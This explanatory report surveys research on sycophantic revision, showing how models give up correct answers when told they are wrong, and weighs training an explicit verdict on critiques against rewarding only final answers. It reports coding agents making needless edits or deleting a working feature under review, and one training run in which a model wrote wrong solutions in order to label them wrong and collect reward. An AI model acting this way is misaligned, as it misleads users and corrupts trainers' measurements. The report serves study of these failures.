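# Training language models to judge whether feedback is correct before they revise

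## What happens when a model is told it is wrong

Chat assistants and coding agents built on large language models usually write more than one version of an answer. The model revises its answer when a user objects, a second model reviews the work, or the model rereads the answer and reports a fault. Revision can fix mistakes, but it can also replace correct work with errors, because models often change a right answer when someone merely says that it is wrong. Researchers classify this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

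One proposed remedy is to train the model to judge whether the criticism is correct, explain its judgment, and only then revise or decline to revise. The argument for this training starts from how models behave without it.

### From question to final answer

The model receives a question or a task, such as a bug to fix, and writes a draft, which may be an answer, a text or a piece of code. It then receives a critique, a message claiming that something in the draft is wrong or should change. The model may state a verdict on whether the critique is valid, partly valid or invalid, and explain why. It then gives a final answer, which may repeat the draft.

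In this report, a verdict is the author model's judgment on a critique of its draft. Many systems leave out this optional step, including the pipeline in Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. The author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numeric answers. A reviewer model judged each draft without seeing the reference answer and wrote either ACCEPT or REJECT, with a critique. After a REJECT, the author model received its solution and the critique and revised once. It never stated a verdict, so its judgment on the critique was implicit and showed only in whether its answer changed. A model capitulates when it gives up a correct draft because of an invalid critique.

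### What a critique can get right or wrong

A critique can claim that a draft contains an error, say where the error is, and propose a fix, and any one of these can be wrong on its own. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a paper on models that build web pages and repair them from written criticism, gives examples. Sometimes the critic objects to a feature that already works. In another case, the critic finds a real fault in how a page matches types, but its advice omits the counts that each tab had to display, so the counts are still missing after the model follows it. In a third, two critiques of the same page agree on which requirements fail, but only one identifies the cause, which is a confusion between opening a petition and signing it.

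A model that knows the correct answer can still misidentify where a solution goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first wrong step in written solutions. Giving them the correct final answer reduced the share of flawed solutions they missed from 38.3 to 16.5 percent, but raised the share of cases in which they flagged a step after the first error from 20.9 to 34.7 percent.

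From here on, a critique counts as valid if its claim about the draft is true, even if its suggested fix is wrong. A model can therefore be right to accept a complaint and reject the fix. Other work uses different criteria. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which sorts developers' replies to code-review comments written by AI agents, groups reports of non-existent problems with factually wrong suggestions. In one example, an agent complained about the grammar of a message, and the developer replied that it already used the correct singular. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) asks that critiques of video captions be accurate, complete and constructive. A critique that names only one of three errors fails that standard but is valid here.

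If the whole critique is "this is wrong", it is valid exactly when the draft is wrong, so judging the critique is the same task as judging the draft. The critique gives the model nothing new to check except the fact that someone objected, and how much that should count depends on how often the objector is right.

When a critique makes a specific claim, judging whether the critique is valid is different from judging whether the draft is correct. For example, the draft "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 418" is wrong because the sum is 408. The critique "you added 340 and 68 incorrectly" is valid, but "17 × 4 is 78, not 68" is invalid. To tell them apart, the model needs to check one sum and one multiplication. A critique can also be valid when the draft's conclusion is right, as when a proof skips a case in which the theorem still holds. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique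 as a claim together with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts it as valid if a given verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. This doesn't guarantee that the critique is true, because a verifier can err, but a training program can apply the test.

### Four transitions and what they do to accuracy

If a grader marks drafts and final answers as right or wrong, every case makes one of four transitions: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong. Two rates summarise them. The flip rate f is the share of initially correct drafts that end up wrong. The recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong drafts that end up correct. With A for the accuracy of the drafts,

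final accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)r

The first term counts the correct drafts that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong drafts that the model corrects. Suppose A = 0.60, f = 0.42 and r = 0.13, which are close to the rates in the study of small models described below. Of 100 drafts, 60 start out right, and the model changes about 25 of those to wrong answers. It corrects about 5 of the 40 wrong ones. Final accuracy is 0.348 + 0.052 = 0.40, so a round of criticism lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

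Telling a model that it is wrong raises accuracy only when (1 − A)r is larger than Af, or equivalently when A is below r/(f + r). For the rates above, that threshold is 0.24, so the criticism helps only if fewer than 24 percent of the model's drafts are correct. The condition is harder to meet for more accurate models, because they have more correct drafts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. If 90 percent of drafts are correct and the flip rate is only 5 percent, the recovery rate has to exceed 45 percent for accuracy to rise.

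The rate at which a model abandons right answers depends on the denominator used. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about audio, and counts 1,132 responses in which the model, without any outside feedback, interrupted itself with a phrase like "let me listen again". Of these, 668 stayed right, 56 went from right to wrong, 99 went from wrong to right, and 309 stayed wrong. The 56 losses are 4.9 percent of all the responses, but the flip rate is 7.7 percent because it counts only the 724 that began right. The recovery rate, measured over the 408 that began wrong, is 24.3 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 64.0 to 67.8 percent.

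A low flip rate can also hide a reviewer that often rejects correct solutions, as happened in Tanveer's mathematics pipeline. Drafts were right on 52 of the 100 problems. When the reviewer was a copy of the author model, it rejected 18 of those 52 correct solutions. The author model changed its answer in 3 of the 18 cases, and all 3 became wrong. The flip rate was therefore under 6 percent, but only because the author model kept its answer after most of the invalid critiques. If it had followed all 18 and every answer had become wrong, final accuracy would have been 43 percent instead of the 58 percent Tanveer measured. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct solution. No correct answers became wrong, and accuracy rose to 64 percent. The flip rate f therefore depends on both how often invalid critiques arrive and how often the model yields to them. As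 Tanveer notes, this is a pilot with one author model and 100 problems, but f combines these two quantities whatever the numbers.

### Objections with nothing behind them

The simplest test of capitulation is to object to every answer, right or wrong, without giving a reason. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, ran this test on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset. After each answer, they received one of four scripted objections: simple doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an expression of distress, or a statement that everyone else disagreed.

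Qwen flipped to a wrong answer in 41.8 percent of the episodes that began with a right one, and Llama in 43.1 percent. The same objections turned wrong answers into right ones in 12.5 and 14.0 percent of episodes, respectively. The authors point out that some asymmetry is expected, because there are many wrong answers to move to and only one right one. The figures for corrected answers are based on only 34 questions per model.

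Two scoring choices matter when comparing flip rates. Aamir and Bin Adil counted flips separately from abandonments, in which the model withdraws its answer without committing to another. Abandonment was rare in Qwen (1.4 percent) and less so in Llama (8.2 percent), but the user loses the correct answer in both flips and abandonments. They also had a language model grade the final answer each response committed to. Searching the response for the correct string would have understated capitulation by 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, because a model that retracts a correct answer usually still mentions it.

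Their follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found considerably milder effects. Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 568 questions, with five wordings of each objection. The original two models now flipped less, and the balance between flips and recoveries improved steadily with size. They had predicted that objections would turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers right at every size, and they report that the prediction failed. The last column below applies the threshold r/(f + r) to their rates.

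| Model | Study | Flip rate | Recovery rate | Objecting to every draft helps if draft accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | first | 41.8% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | first | 43.1% | 14.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | follow-up | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | follow-up | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | follow-up | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | follow-up | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |
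| Qwen2.5-14B | follow-up | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |

The paper describes the operation as roughly neutral for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters or more. These models do fix wrong drafts and spoil right ones at about the same rate, but this leaves accuracy unchanged only if about half of the drafts are right. A model that gets 80 percent right would still lose accuracy. The recovery rates are also noisy, as the paper notes.

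### Objections that come with an argument

A wrong argument might do less damage than bare doubt because it gives the model something to examine. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. They first instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, a model answered the question. If its answer was correct, it then saw the argument, introduced by a neutral sentence saying, roughly, that this reasoning supports another choice. The prompt did not cite an expert, express distress or claim that anybody disagreed.

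Flip rates ranged from 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, with a mean of 48.7 percent. GPT-5.1 flipped on 23.4 percent. Argument length had little effect on the average. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 points on average. When one model's arguments were used to challenge another, the identity of the challenged model explained 76.7 percent of the variance and that of the arguer 12.0 percent.

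Models gave up 20.9 percent of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues speculate that formal subjects allow step-by-step verification, while the humanities leave room for plausible alternatives. If so, a specific critique protects a correct draft only when the model can check the specifics.

The researchers measured these rates with the models' reasoning modes switched off, and reasoning might have allowed more checking. Every argument was for a wrong option, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. Such a model would also ignore valid feedback, a failure that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures separately from giving in without good reason.

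*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment in which GPT-4T and GPT-5.2 each kept all 20 correct answers after criticism of their reasoning, as long as the message did not say that the model had been wrong before. With only 20 cases per model, the experiment could easily have missed a true flip rate of several percent. The finding is consistent with the MMLU result, since a comment on the structure of an argument does not push the model toward any particular wrong answer.

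### Newer models and working code

Most of the models in these experiments are small or a generation old. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven recent commercial models, with and without the user's objection, so that ordinary variation between answers did not count as an effect. On short moral scenarios, a user who stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 points, while a user who mildly disputed the answer moved it by 4.7. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13.1 and 21.7, and Claude Opus 5 did not move. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other (a mean rank correlation of −0.01). The moral scenarios have no agreed right answer, so these shifts can't be counted as errors, but they show that a flip rate measured with one style of critique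 does not carry over to another.

Coding agents still often give in to mistaken criticism and edit files unnecessarily. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56 to 80 percent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Sometimes a request for a fix is enough to prompt an edit. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents received a correct code change with instructions to review and fix it. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs and deleted the feature in the other 5. These runs covered only five code changes, so the rates are rough.

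Mistaken complaints also occur in practice. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of which were wrong. The strict reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct implementations, while the lenient ones accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong ones. An agent that obeys a strict reviewer will therefore rework a lot of correct code.

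A good recovery rate does not prove that a model weighed the critique. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models play students who hold a misconception. The paper finds that stronger models produce the right correction even when the feedback is irrelevant to their mistake, apparently because they solve the problem again from scratch.

### What ordinary training does to the response

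Supervised fine-tuning starts from an existing model and a set of example inputs, each paired with the output the trainer wants. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make every token of the wanted outputs more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their flaws. To teach a model to judge feedback this way, someone has to supply conversations in which a correct verdict on the feedback comes before the revision.

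Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model generates its own outputs, a rule scores each one with a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable. In the basic form, the reward applies to the output as a whole. If the rule scores only the final answer, an output with a mistaken verdict that reaches a correct answer by luck gets full reward, and training reinforces the mistaken verdict too. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the draft and the final answer are correct. A verdict reward is given separately for stating the right verdict.

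In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) show that training on correct answers alone can change how a model responds to criticism. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 explanations by a larger model. The second was supervised fine-tuning on those of the smaller model's own outputs that had the correct product. The third was preference optimisation, a method related to reinforcement learning that raises the probability of the better output in a pair relative to the worse one. Accuracy on first answers rose from 28.7 to 38.9 to 41.6 percent.

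The researchers then told the model that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, and asked it to find the error and give the right product. The model abandoned 31.0 percent of its correct answers after the first stage, 21.5 percent after the second and 32.3 percent after the third. It corrected 6.3, 6.0 and 6.4 percent of its wrong answers, respectively. For the third stage, the formula gives a final accuracy of 31.9 percent, which matches the measured value.

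When a control message neutrally asked the model to review its work, the model lost only 3 to 6 percent of its correct answers, so the larger losses come from telling it that it is wrong, not from having it look again. Surprisingly, sampling a fresh answer with no feedback fixed about 17 percent of the wrong answers at every stage, nearly three times as many as truthfully telling the model that its answer was wrong. Part of the reason may be that the chat format removes the model's earlier reasoning, so the model saw its answer but not how it had reached it.

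The model's answers did not hold up better under criticism as its chemistry improved. Telling the model it was "incorrect" lowered its accuracy, relative to a neutral review, by 3.7 points after the first training stage and 9.2 points after the third. The training examples in all three stages went straight from a reaction to its product, and none included a critique for the model to judge.

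## The case for training an explicit verdict

Whether adding critiques to the chemistry model's training examples would fix the problem depends on what the examples teach the model to do with them. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, training a model on a question, a critique and a revised answer may teach it to follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones. If every critique in the data is followed by an improved answer, the model never sees a case where following a critique is a mistake.

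Some revision prompts also encourage models to follow feedback without questioning it. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the prompts tell the revising model that an impartial judge, or an expert on mathematics, has commented on the answer, and ask it to revise according to the suggestions. They don't give the model the option of replying that the judge is mistaken. But in the tests in *MulFeRL* (2026), feedback that misjudged the draft consistently made revisions worse, even for models trained to use feedback.

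The alternative is to make the judgment on the critique part of the output and to train it directly.

### What a verdict gives the trainer

A verdict takes one of a few fixed values, so a program can compare it with a label. If the critique only claims that the answer is wrong, producing the label takes almost no extra work, because the program already compares the draft with a reference answer. Labeling more specific critiques takes more work. A failing test can confirm a complaint about code in seconds, but checking a complaint about a proof may require an expert.

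An explicit verdict also lets training reward the model's judgment directly, whether or not the final answer is correct. Under an outcome-only reward, such as the one in *ReCrit* (2026), a model that accepts a valid critique but makes an arithmetic error in the revision scores the same as a model that refused to change anything. If revisions succeed half the time, half of the sound judgments on wrong drafts earn no reward, while a mistaken judgment still earns full reward if the final answer happens to be right.

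The advantage grows when a critique makes several points. Suppose a reviewer claims that a function fails on an empty list, that it returns the wrong type, and that it should use recursion. The first claim is true, the second is false, and the recursive version would crash on long inputs. If the model acts on all three and the tests fail, an outcome-only reward gives one number for all three decisions and doesn't show which were wrong, whereas a verdict on each point can be rewarded separately.

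Finally, a person can check written reasons. If a model writes "Rejected: the list cannot be empty here, because the caller returns early", the reader can look at the caller to see whether that is true. If the model leaves its code unchanged without explanation, the reader has nothing to check and can't tell whether it considered the complaint or missed it. This benefit is the least certain of the four, because a model can write reasons that played no part in its decision. Separate tests are needed to show that the reasons affected the decision.

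### The recipe, with two examples

No single system follows the whole recipe, but the parts fit together as follows.

1. Sample drafts from the model to be trained, on questions with known answers, and keep both right and wrong ones.
2. Attach critiques of known validity, in roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid. The two kinds should match in tone, length and detail. Otherwise the model can learn to reject, say, short critiques.
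3. Write a target output for each case, in the order reasons, verdict, then revision or refusal. A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on the words before it, so reasons can influence a verdict only if they precede it.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets, so that it learns the format and a first approximation of the skill.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, rewarding the verdict as well as the final answer.
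6. In use, let the model revise only the points that it has accepted. A program can enforce this by reading the verdicts and keeping the draft wherever the model rejected the critique.

The table gives two invented training examples. The model receives the first three rows, and training adjusts it to produce the last three.

| | Invalid critique | Valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A shop raises a price of 80 euros by 25 percent, then cuts the new price by 20 percent. What is the final price? | A shop raises a price of 60 euros by 50 percent, then cuts the new price by 40 percent. What is the final price? |
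| Draft | 80 × 1.25 = 100. 20 percent of 100 is 20. 100 − 20 = 80 euros. | 60 × 1.5 = 90. 40 percent of 60 is 24. 90 − 24 = 66 euros. |
| Critique | The draft takes the cut from the wrong price. 20 percent of 80 is 16, so the answer is 84 euros. | The draft takes the cut from the wrong price. It should use the raised price, so the answer is 56 euros. |
| Reasons | The question applies the cut to the new price, which is 100. The draft used 100. The critique uses 80, the price before the rise. | The question applies the cut to the new price, which is 90. The draft used 60, the price before the rise. |
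| Verdict | Invalid | Valid |
| Final answer | Unchanged: 80 euros. | 40 percent of 90 is 36, and 90 − 36 = 54 euros. The critique's figure of 56 is a slip. |

Both critiques open with the same sentence, so the model can't tell from the wording which one to accept and has to go back to the question. Copying the critic's answer also fails, because even the valid critique ends in a wrong number. In the reinforcement stage, an output that accepted the second critique and answered 56 would get the verdict reward but not the answer reward. When a critique makes several points, the model gives a reason and a verdict for each one, then revises once.

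### How existing systems build the pieces

Most systems that train something like a verdict have the model judge its own draft. A model faces the same task when a user says only "this is wrong," but the task doesn't involve checking someone else's specific claim.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, built an early version of this training for models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Each training example contains a multiple-choice question, a model's sampled answer with its reasoning, and a fixed sentence saying whether that answer is correct. If it is wrong, the example continues with a new analysis and the right answer. Because the wrong first answer is part of the output the model imitates, ordinary fine-tuning would also teach it to write wrong answers. Han and colleagues therefore excluded wrong first answers from the training loss, so the model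 learned only from the verdict and the correction in those examples.

Han and colleagues' format puts the verdict before the analysis of the options, the reverse of the recipe's order, so the analysis can't inform the verdict. Self-correction raised the accuracy of CuteGPT and ChatGLM models by 2.3 to 5.6 points and that of Llama2 and Vicuna by less than half a point. The smaller CuteGPT started at 25.2 percent on a test with four options per question, which is about chance, so its gain is little evidence of judgment. One printed example also shows how a bad label can occur. Its "correct" answer pairs the letter D with the text of option E, and the verdict sentence confirms it. This may be a misprint, but Han and colleagues graded answers by matching the option in the text, and a matcher that checked only the letter would miss this kind of error.

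The models in *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also judge their own drafts. These models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, alternate between solving a mathematics problem and checking the solution. A simple program labels each check CORRECT, which ends the process, or INCORRECT, which leads to another attempt. Each model trained on about 3,000 to 4,600 examples, each containing one to four attempts. The failed attempts came from the model's own answers, so it practised on the kinds of mistake it makes. As in the earlier work, training did not teach the model to produce the wrong attempts.

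Ma and colleagues compared two ways for a model to check a solution. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and compares answers. In "confirmative" verification, it examines the solution without re-solving the problem. Models strongly tend toward the first method and often re-solved the problem even when told not to. Re-solving approved more of the right drafts, while checking without re-solving caught more of the wrong ones. They trained their models on confirmative verification because its errors were more balanced, but that choice looks doubtful once the calculation later in this report accounts for how much harm each kind of error does.

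In one version of the reinforcement stage, every attempt and every check earned +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The training program compared each check only with others made after the same record of successes and failures, such as two failed attempts. A second version rewarded only the last answer. Rewarding the checks improved the accuracy of the verdicts more, but it did not produce better answers. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests was 38.2 percent with rewarded checks and 40.3 percent without them for the Llama model, 44.2 and 44.1 for Qwen2, and 62.0 and 62.4 for Qwen2.5-Math. The last two pairs are effectively ties. Anyone who argues that rewarding verdicts improves final accuracy has to explain why it didn't here.

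In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first asked two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to critique their own solutions. The smaller model never produced an informative critique, and the larger did so in 8.5 percent of cases. The researchers then wrote training critiques in a fixed order: an analysis, suggestions for improvement, and a judgment of correct or incorrect. One example concerns a puzzle about how many residents own all four of a set of items. According to the analysis, the solution wrongly adds the groups owning "exactly two" and "exactly three" items to find the number owning all four. The suggestions are to use inclusion-exclusion and set up equations from the known totals, without giving the answer, and the judgment is "Incorrect".

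To build the data, the researchers had a strong model answer each question and used a program to compare its answer with the known correct one. They then told a strong model whether the answer was right and asked it to write a critique that ended in that judgment, without mentioning that it had been told. If the answer was wrong, the model also wrote a revision, and the researchers discarded the example if the revision was still wrong. This guarantees that every verdict is correct. But the model knew the verdict before it wrote the critique, so the reasons it gave may not be enough to reach that verdict without being told.

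The final training set had only 1,730 examples, including some ordinary solutions without critiques. When the trained model judges its previous answer correct, the program stops and returns that answer, ignoring anything the model writes next. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 51.1 to 61.9 percent for the smaller model and from 64.3 to 75.4 for the larger. Training on the same problems without critiques gave 53.9 and 71.6. On problems from a 2024 competition, the larger model improved from 72.1 to 77.7 before any self-critique and reached 79.8 with it, so most of its gain came from better first answers. The smaller model hardly improved before self-critique (56.7 to 57.3) but reached about 66 after three rounds. The abstract gives a gain of 18.2 points on one test, but the results table shows an increase from 54.4 to 68.6, which is 14.2 points.

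Only one of these systems has a model criticise a critique. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to go through another model's solution step by step and find the first error. To make the training examples, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a critique of each step. It then wrote a second critique, which either examined the step in a different way or looked for flaws in the first critique. Finally, it merged the two into one long critique.

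In the finished data, the first critique wrongly called 738 of the 23,706 correct steps mistaken, and the second critique overruled it. These cases are close to rejecting an invalid critique from somebody else, although the model was reviewing its own work. For 565 of the 4,100 incorrect steps, the first critique missed the error and the second caught it. These counts don't measure how often second critiques succeed, because the researchers kept a solution only if every second judgment matched the human label.

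They then trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on about 4,500 such critiques and applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right final judgment and 0 otherwise. Its score on error-finding tests, which combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after the first stage and to 67.1 after the second. Human labels for each step are expensive, so the researchers also tried automatic ones. They cut a solution off after each step, had a model finish it several times, and marked the first step after which every continuation failed as the first error. The critic trained with these labels scored 63.5. A similar method could supply labels for critiques that claim an error at a particular place.

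Better judgments also led to better revisions. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.0 percent of 500 mathematics problems, then revised only the solutions that the critic judged wrong. Its accuracy fell to 72.2 percent with an untrained critic and rose to 77.2 percent with the trained one. In terms of the earlier formula, training the critic cut the flip rate from 3.5 to 1.9 percent and raised the recovery rate from 3.1 to 17.7 percent.

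### More labels than accept and reject

A single verdict can't show which parts of a critique are right and which are wrong. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides critiques into units that each address one flaw and have five fields: the sentence at fault, a description of the flaw, the criterion it violates, its severity and a suggested revision. Any field can be wrong. Human annotators defined seven labels for these units, each with a score for how bad the error is. The last column of the table, which is not part of the paper's scheme, gives a sensible response for a model receiving such feedback.

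| Label for one unit of feedback | Score | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a helpful suggestion | 0 | Accept and revise |
| Criticises a sentence that has no flaw | 5 | Reject |
| Names the wrong criterion | 2 | Fix the flaw and ignore the category |
| Misjudges the severity | 1 | Fix the flaw, at a different priority |
| Describes the flaw inaccurately | 4 | Reread the sentence and look for the real flaw |
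| Suggests an unreasonable or harmful change | 4 | Accept the complaint and write a different fix |
| Suggests a reasonable change that doesn't help | 1 | Treat the edit as optional |

Critiques that point to the wrong place have no label of their own. If the sentence they cite is sound, they count as criticism of a flawless sentence, the worst category. Most of the other labels describe critiques that are valid in the sense used here, because the draft has the flaw. A model that could only accept or reject these critiques would either copy a harmful fix or ignore a real flaw.

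Finer labels are harder to verify. GPT-4 assigned the labels and was also one of the four models that wrote the critiques, so it labeled some of its own critiques. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second check when they built pairs of better and worse critiques for reinforcement learning. Four smaller models each revised the answer eight times from each critique, and a pair stayed in the data only if the critique with the better labels also led to better revisions on average.

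### How accurate the verdict has to be

The earlier formula used a flip rate f and a recovery rate r. With a verdict, each of these splits into two steps. A right draft ends up wrong only if the model accepts an invalid critique, at rate a, and the change then spoils the answer, with chance d. A wrong draft ends up right only if the model accepts a valid critique, at rate t, and the revision succeeds, with chance k. So f = ad and r = tk, and

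final accuracy = A(1 − ad) + (1 − A)tk

The formula assumes that every draft receives a critique, that the critique is valid exactly when the draft is wrong, and that a rejected critique leaves the draft unchanged. With A = 0.6, a = 0.2, d = 1, t = 0.7 and k = 0.5, the first term is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the second is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14, for a total of 0.62. A fairly good verdict therefore raises accuracy by two percentage points over the drafts. A model that accepted every critique would end at 20 percent, and one with a perfect verdict would reach 80 percent.

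Accepting invalid critiques hurts final accuracy more than rejecting valid ones. In this example, accepting ten percentage points fewer of the invalid critiques adds six points to final accuracy, while accepting ten points more of the valid ones adds two. The gap grows as drafts improve. If 90 percent of drafts were right, the same verdict would lower accuracy to 75.5 percent. The verdict would raise accuracy above 90 percent only if the model accepted fewer than 4 percent of invalid critiques.

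This is relevant to choosing between the two kinds of checking in *S2R*. When a model judges its own draft wrong, it has in effect accepted a critique, which is invalid if the draft was right and valid if the draft was wrong. The next table applies the formula to a and t from the first check in Ma and colleagues' tests, with the same A, d and k as before.

| Model | Way of checking | Right drafts judged wrong (a) | Wrong drafts judged wrong (t) | Final accuracy from the formula |
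|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | solving again | 12.7% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | without solving again | 22.7% | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | solving again | 9.8% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | without solving again | 23.8% | 70.1% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | solving again | 8.8% | 56.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | without solving again | 17.2% | 68.0% | 63.3% |

Solving the problem again does better for all three models, and for Qwen2-7B the more balanced check makes the answers slightly worse than the drafts. A new attempt at a problem often returns to the same right answer, so d = 1 is too high. Halving d shrinks the gaps but reverses none of them. The comparison also holds k fixed, although a check that explains the error might make the revision more likely to succeed. A balanced verdict is useful mainly when wrong drafts are common.

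### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A verdict reward depends only on the verdict. A model can misread the critique, reason badly and still be rewarded for writing "invalid" when the critique is invalid. If valid and invalid critiques are equally common, random guessing earns half the available reward on average. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *DeepCritic*, treat this as a central difficulty in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. They train models of up to 8 billion parameters both to solve mathematics problems and to judge their own sampled solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0.7 for a correct judgment. They point out that a model rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through wrong steps, but can guess a yes-or-no judgment correctly half the time.

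Training still works when some correct verdicts are lucky. Reasoning that leads to the right verdict nine times in ten earns 0.63 on average, while guessing earns 0.35, so over many samples the reward still favours the better reasoning, though learning is slower. Finer labels reduce the effect of luck, since a guess among seven equally common labels is right only one time in seven. Flawed reasoning that reliably produces the right verdict is a bigger problem. If invalid critiques in the training data tend to sound angrier, a model can score well by rejecting angry critiques without learning to judge their content. Matching valid and invalid critiques in style guards against this better than any change to the reward.

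To reduce the noise, Yang and colleagues estimate how good a critique is by testing whether it leads to a correct revision. After each critique, the model writes one or more revisions. The critique earns a bonus of 0.7 times the fraction of revisions that are correct if it called the solution wrong, or 0.1 times that fraction if it called the solution correct. A critique that labels a solution wrong but misidentifies the error should lead to fewer correct revisions and earn less. With a single revision per critique, which takes the least compute, the bonus improved both solving and judging on a set of 500 problems.

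The bonus doesn't depend on whether the verdict was right, so a critique that calls a right solution wrong can still receive 0.7 if the revision ends up correct, nearly as much as the 0.8 for correctly approving the same solution. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in images with text, avoids this problem. Its critic receives one reward for scoring the draft accurately and another for feedback that produces an observable improvement when a fixed model revises the draft. Feedback that doesn't improve the draft is neutral, so false alarms on right drafts earn no bonus.

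Training on verdicts can go wrong in other ways. Wrong solutions usually outnumber right ones early in training, so a model can score well by calling everything wrong. Yang and colleagues kept one right and one wrong solution per question and discarded questions where all the solutions were right or all were wrong. Judging accuracy reached 78.6 percent with this filter and 74.9 percent without it. When they rewarded only the judgments, on solutions the model wrote during the same training, the model seemed to learn to write wrong solutions and label them all as wrong. Training on a fixed set of solutions prevented this. Rewarding both the solutions and the judgments also worked, and in that setting solutions written during training gave better results than fixed ones.

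Rewarding both skills also made the models better at solving problems. Across five tests, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 59.3 percent of problems, compared with 56.7 percent after training on solutions alone with the same questions. The smaller models gained two to three points. Training converged more slowly, so the method partly trades computation for accuracy. In the joint training, the models judged only their own solutions, although the tests of judging used solutions from other models. All the problems were mathematical, and no model had to judge a critique, so a similar gain from judging critiques is still a conjecture.

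The size of each reward also sets how sure the model must be before it accepts a critique. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that the draft is right and the critique therefore invalid. If both correct verdicts earn the same reward, the model maximises its expected reward by accepting whenever p is below one half. For final accuracy, it should accept only when (1 − p)k is greater than pd, where k is again the chance that a revision succeeds. With d = 1 and k = 0.5, that means accepting only when p is below one third, so a correct rejection should earn twice the reward of a correct acceptance. On the same assumptions, Yang and colleagues' bonus raises the threshold to about 57 percent. They did find that unequal rewards change a model's behaviour as intended. With a reward of 0.8 for correctly calling a solution wrong and 0.6 for correctly approving one, the model approved fewer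 solutions and was right more often when it did. Swapping the two amounts had the opposite effect.

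## The case for rewarding only the final answer

A trainer can control how readily a model accepts critiques without asking it for a verdict on each one. The trainer does this by setting a different reward for each of the four combinations of right or wrong draft and right or wrong final answer. People who favour this approach consider the verdict unnecessary, because users want a right answer, and a model that keeps its right drafts and corrects its wrong ones has judged its critiques well even if it never states a judgement.

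Outcome-only rewards also require only a way to check answers, with no labels for the critiques. A model that must give a reason and a verdict on each point of a ten-point review writes ten short judgments before its first useful edit. It may also learn to write these judgments by formula. If every training example contains the sentence "the critique is mistaken because the draft already covers this", the model can choose its answer some other way and then write that sentence.

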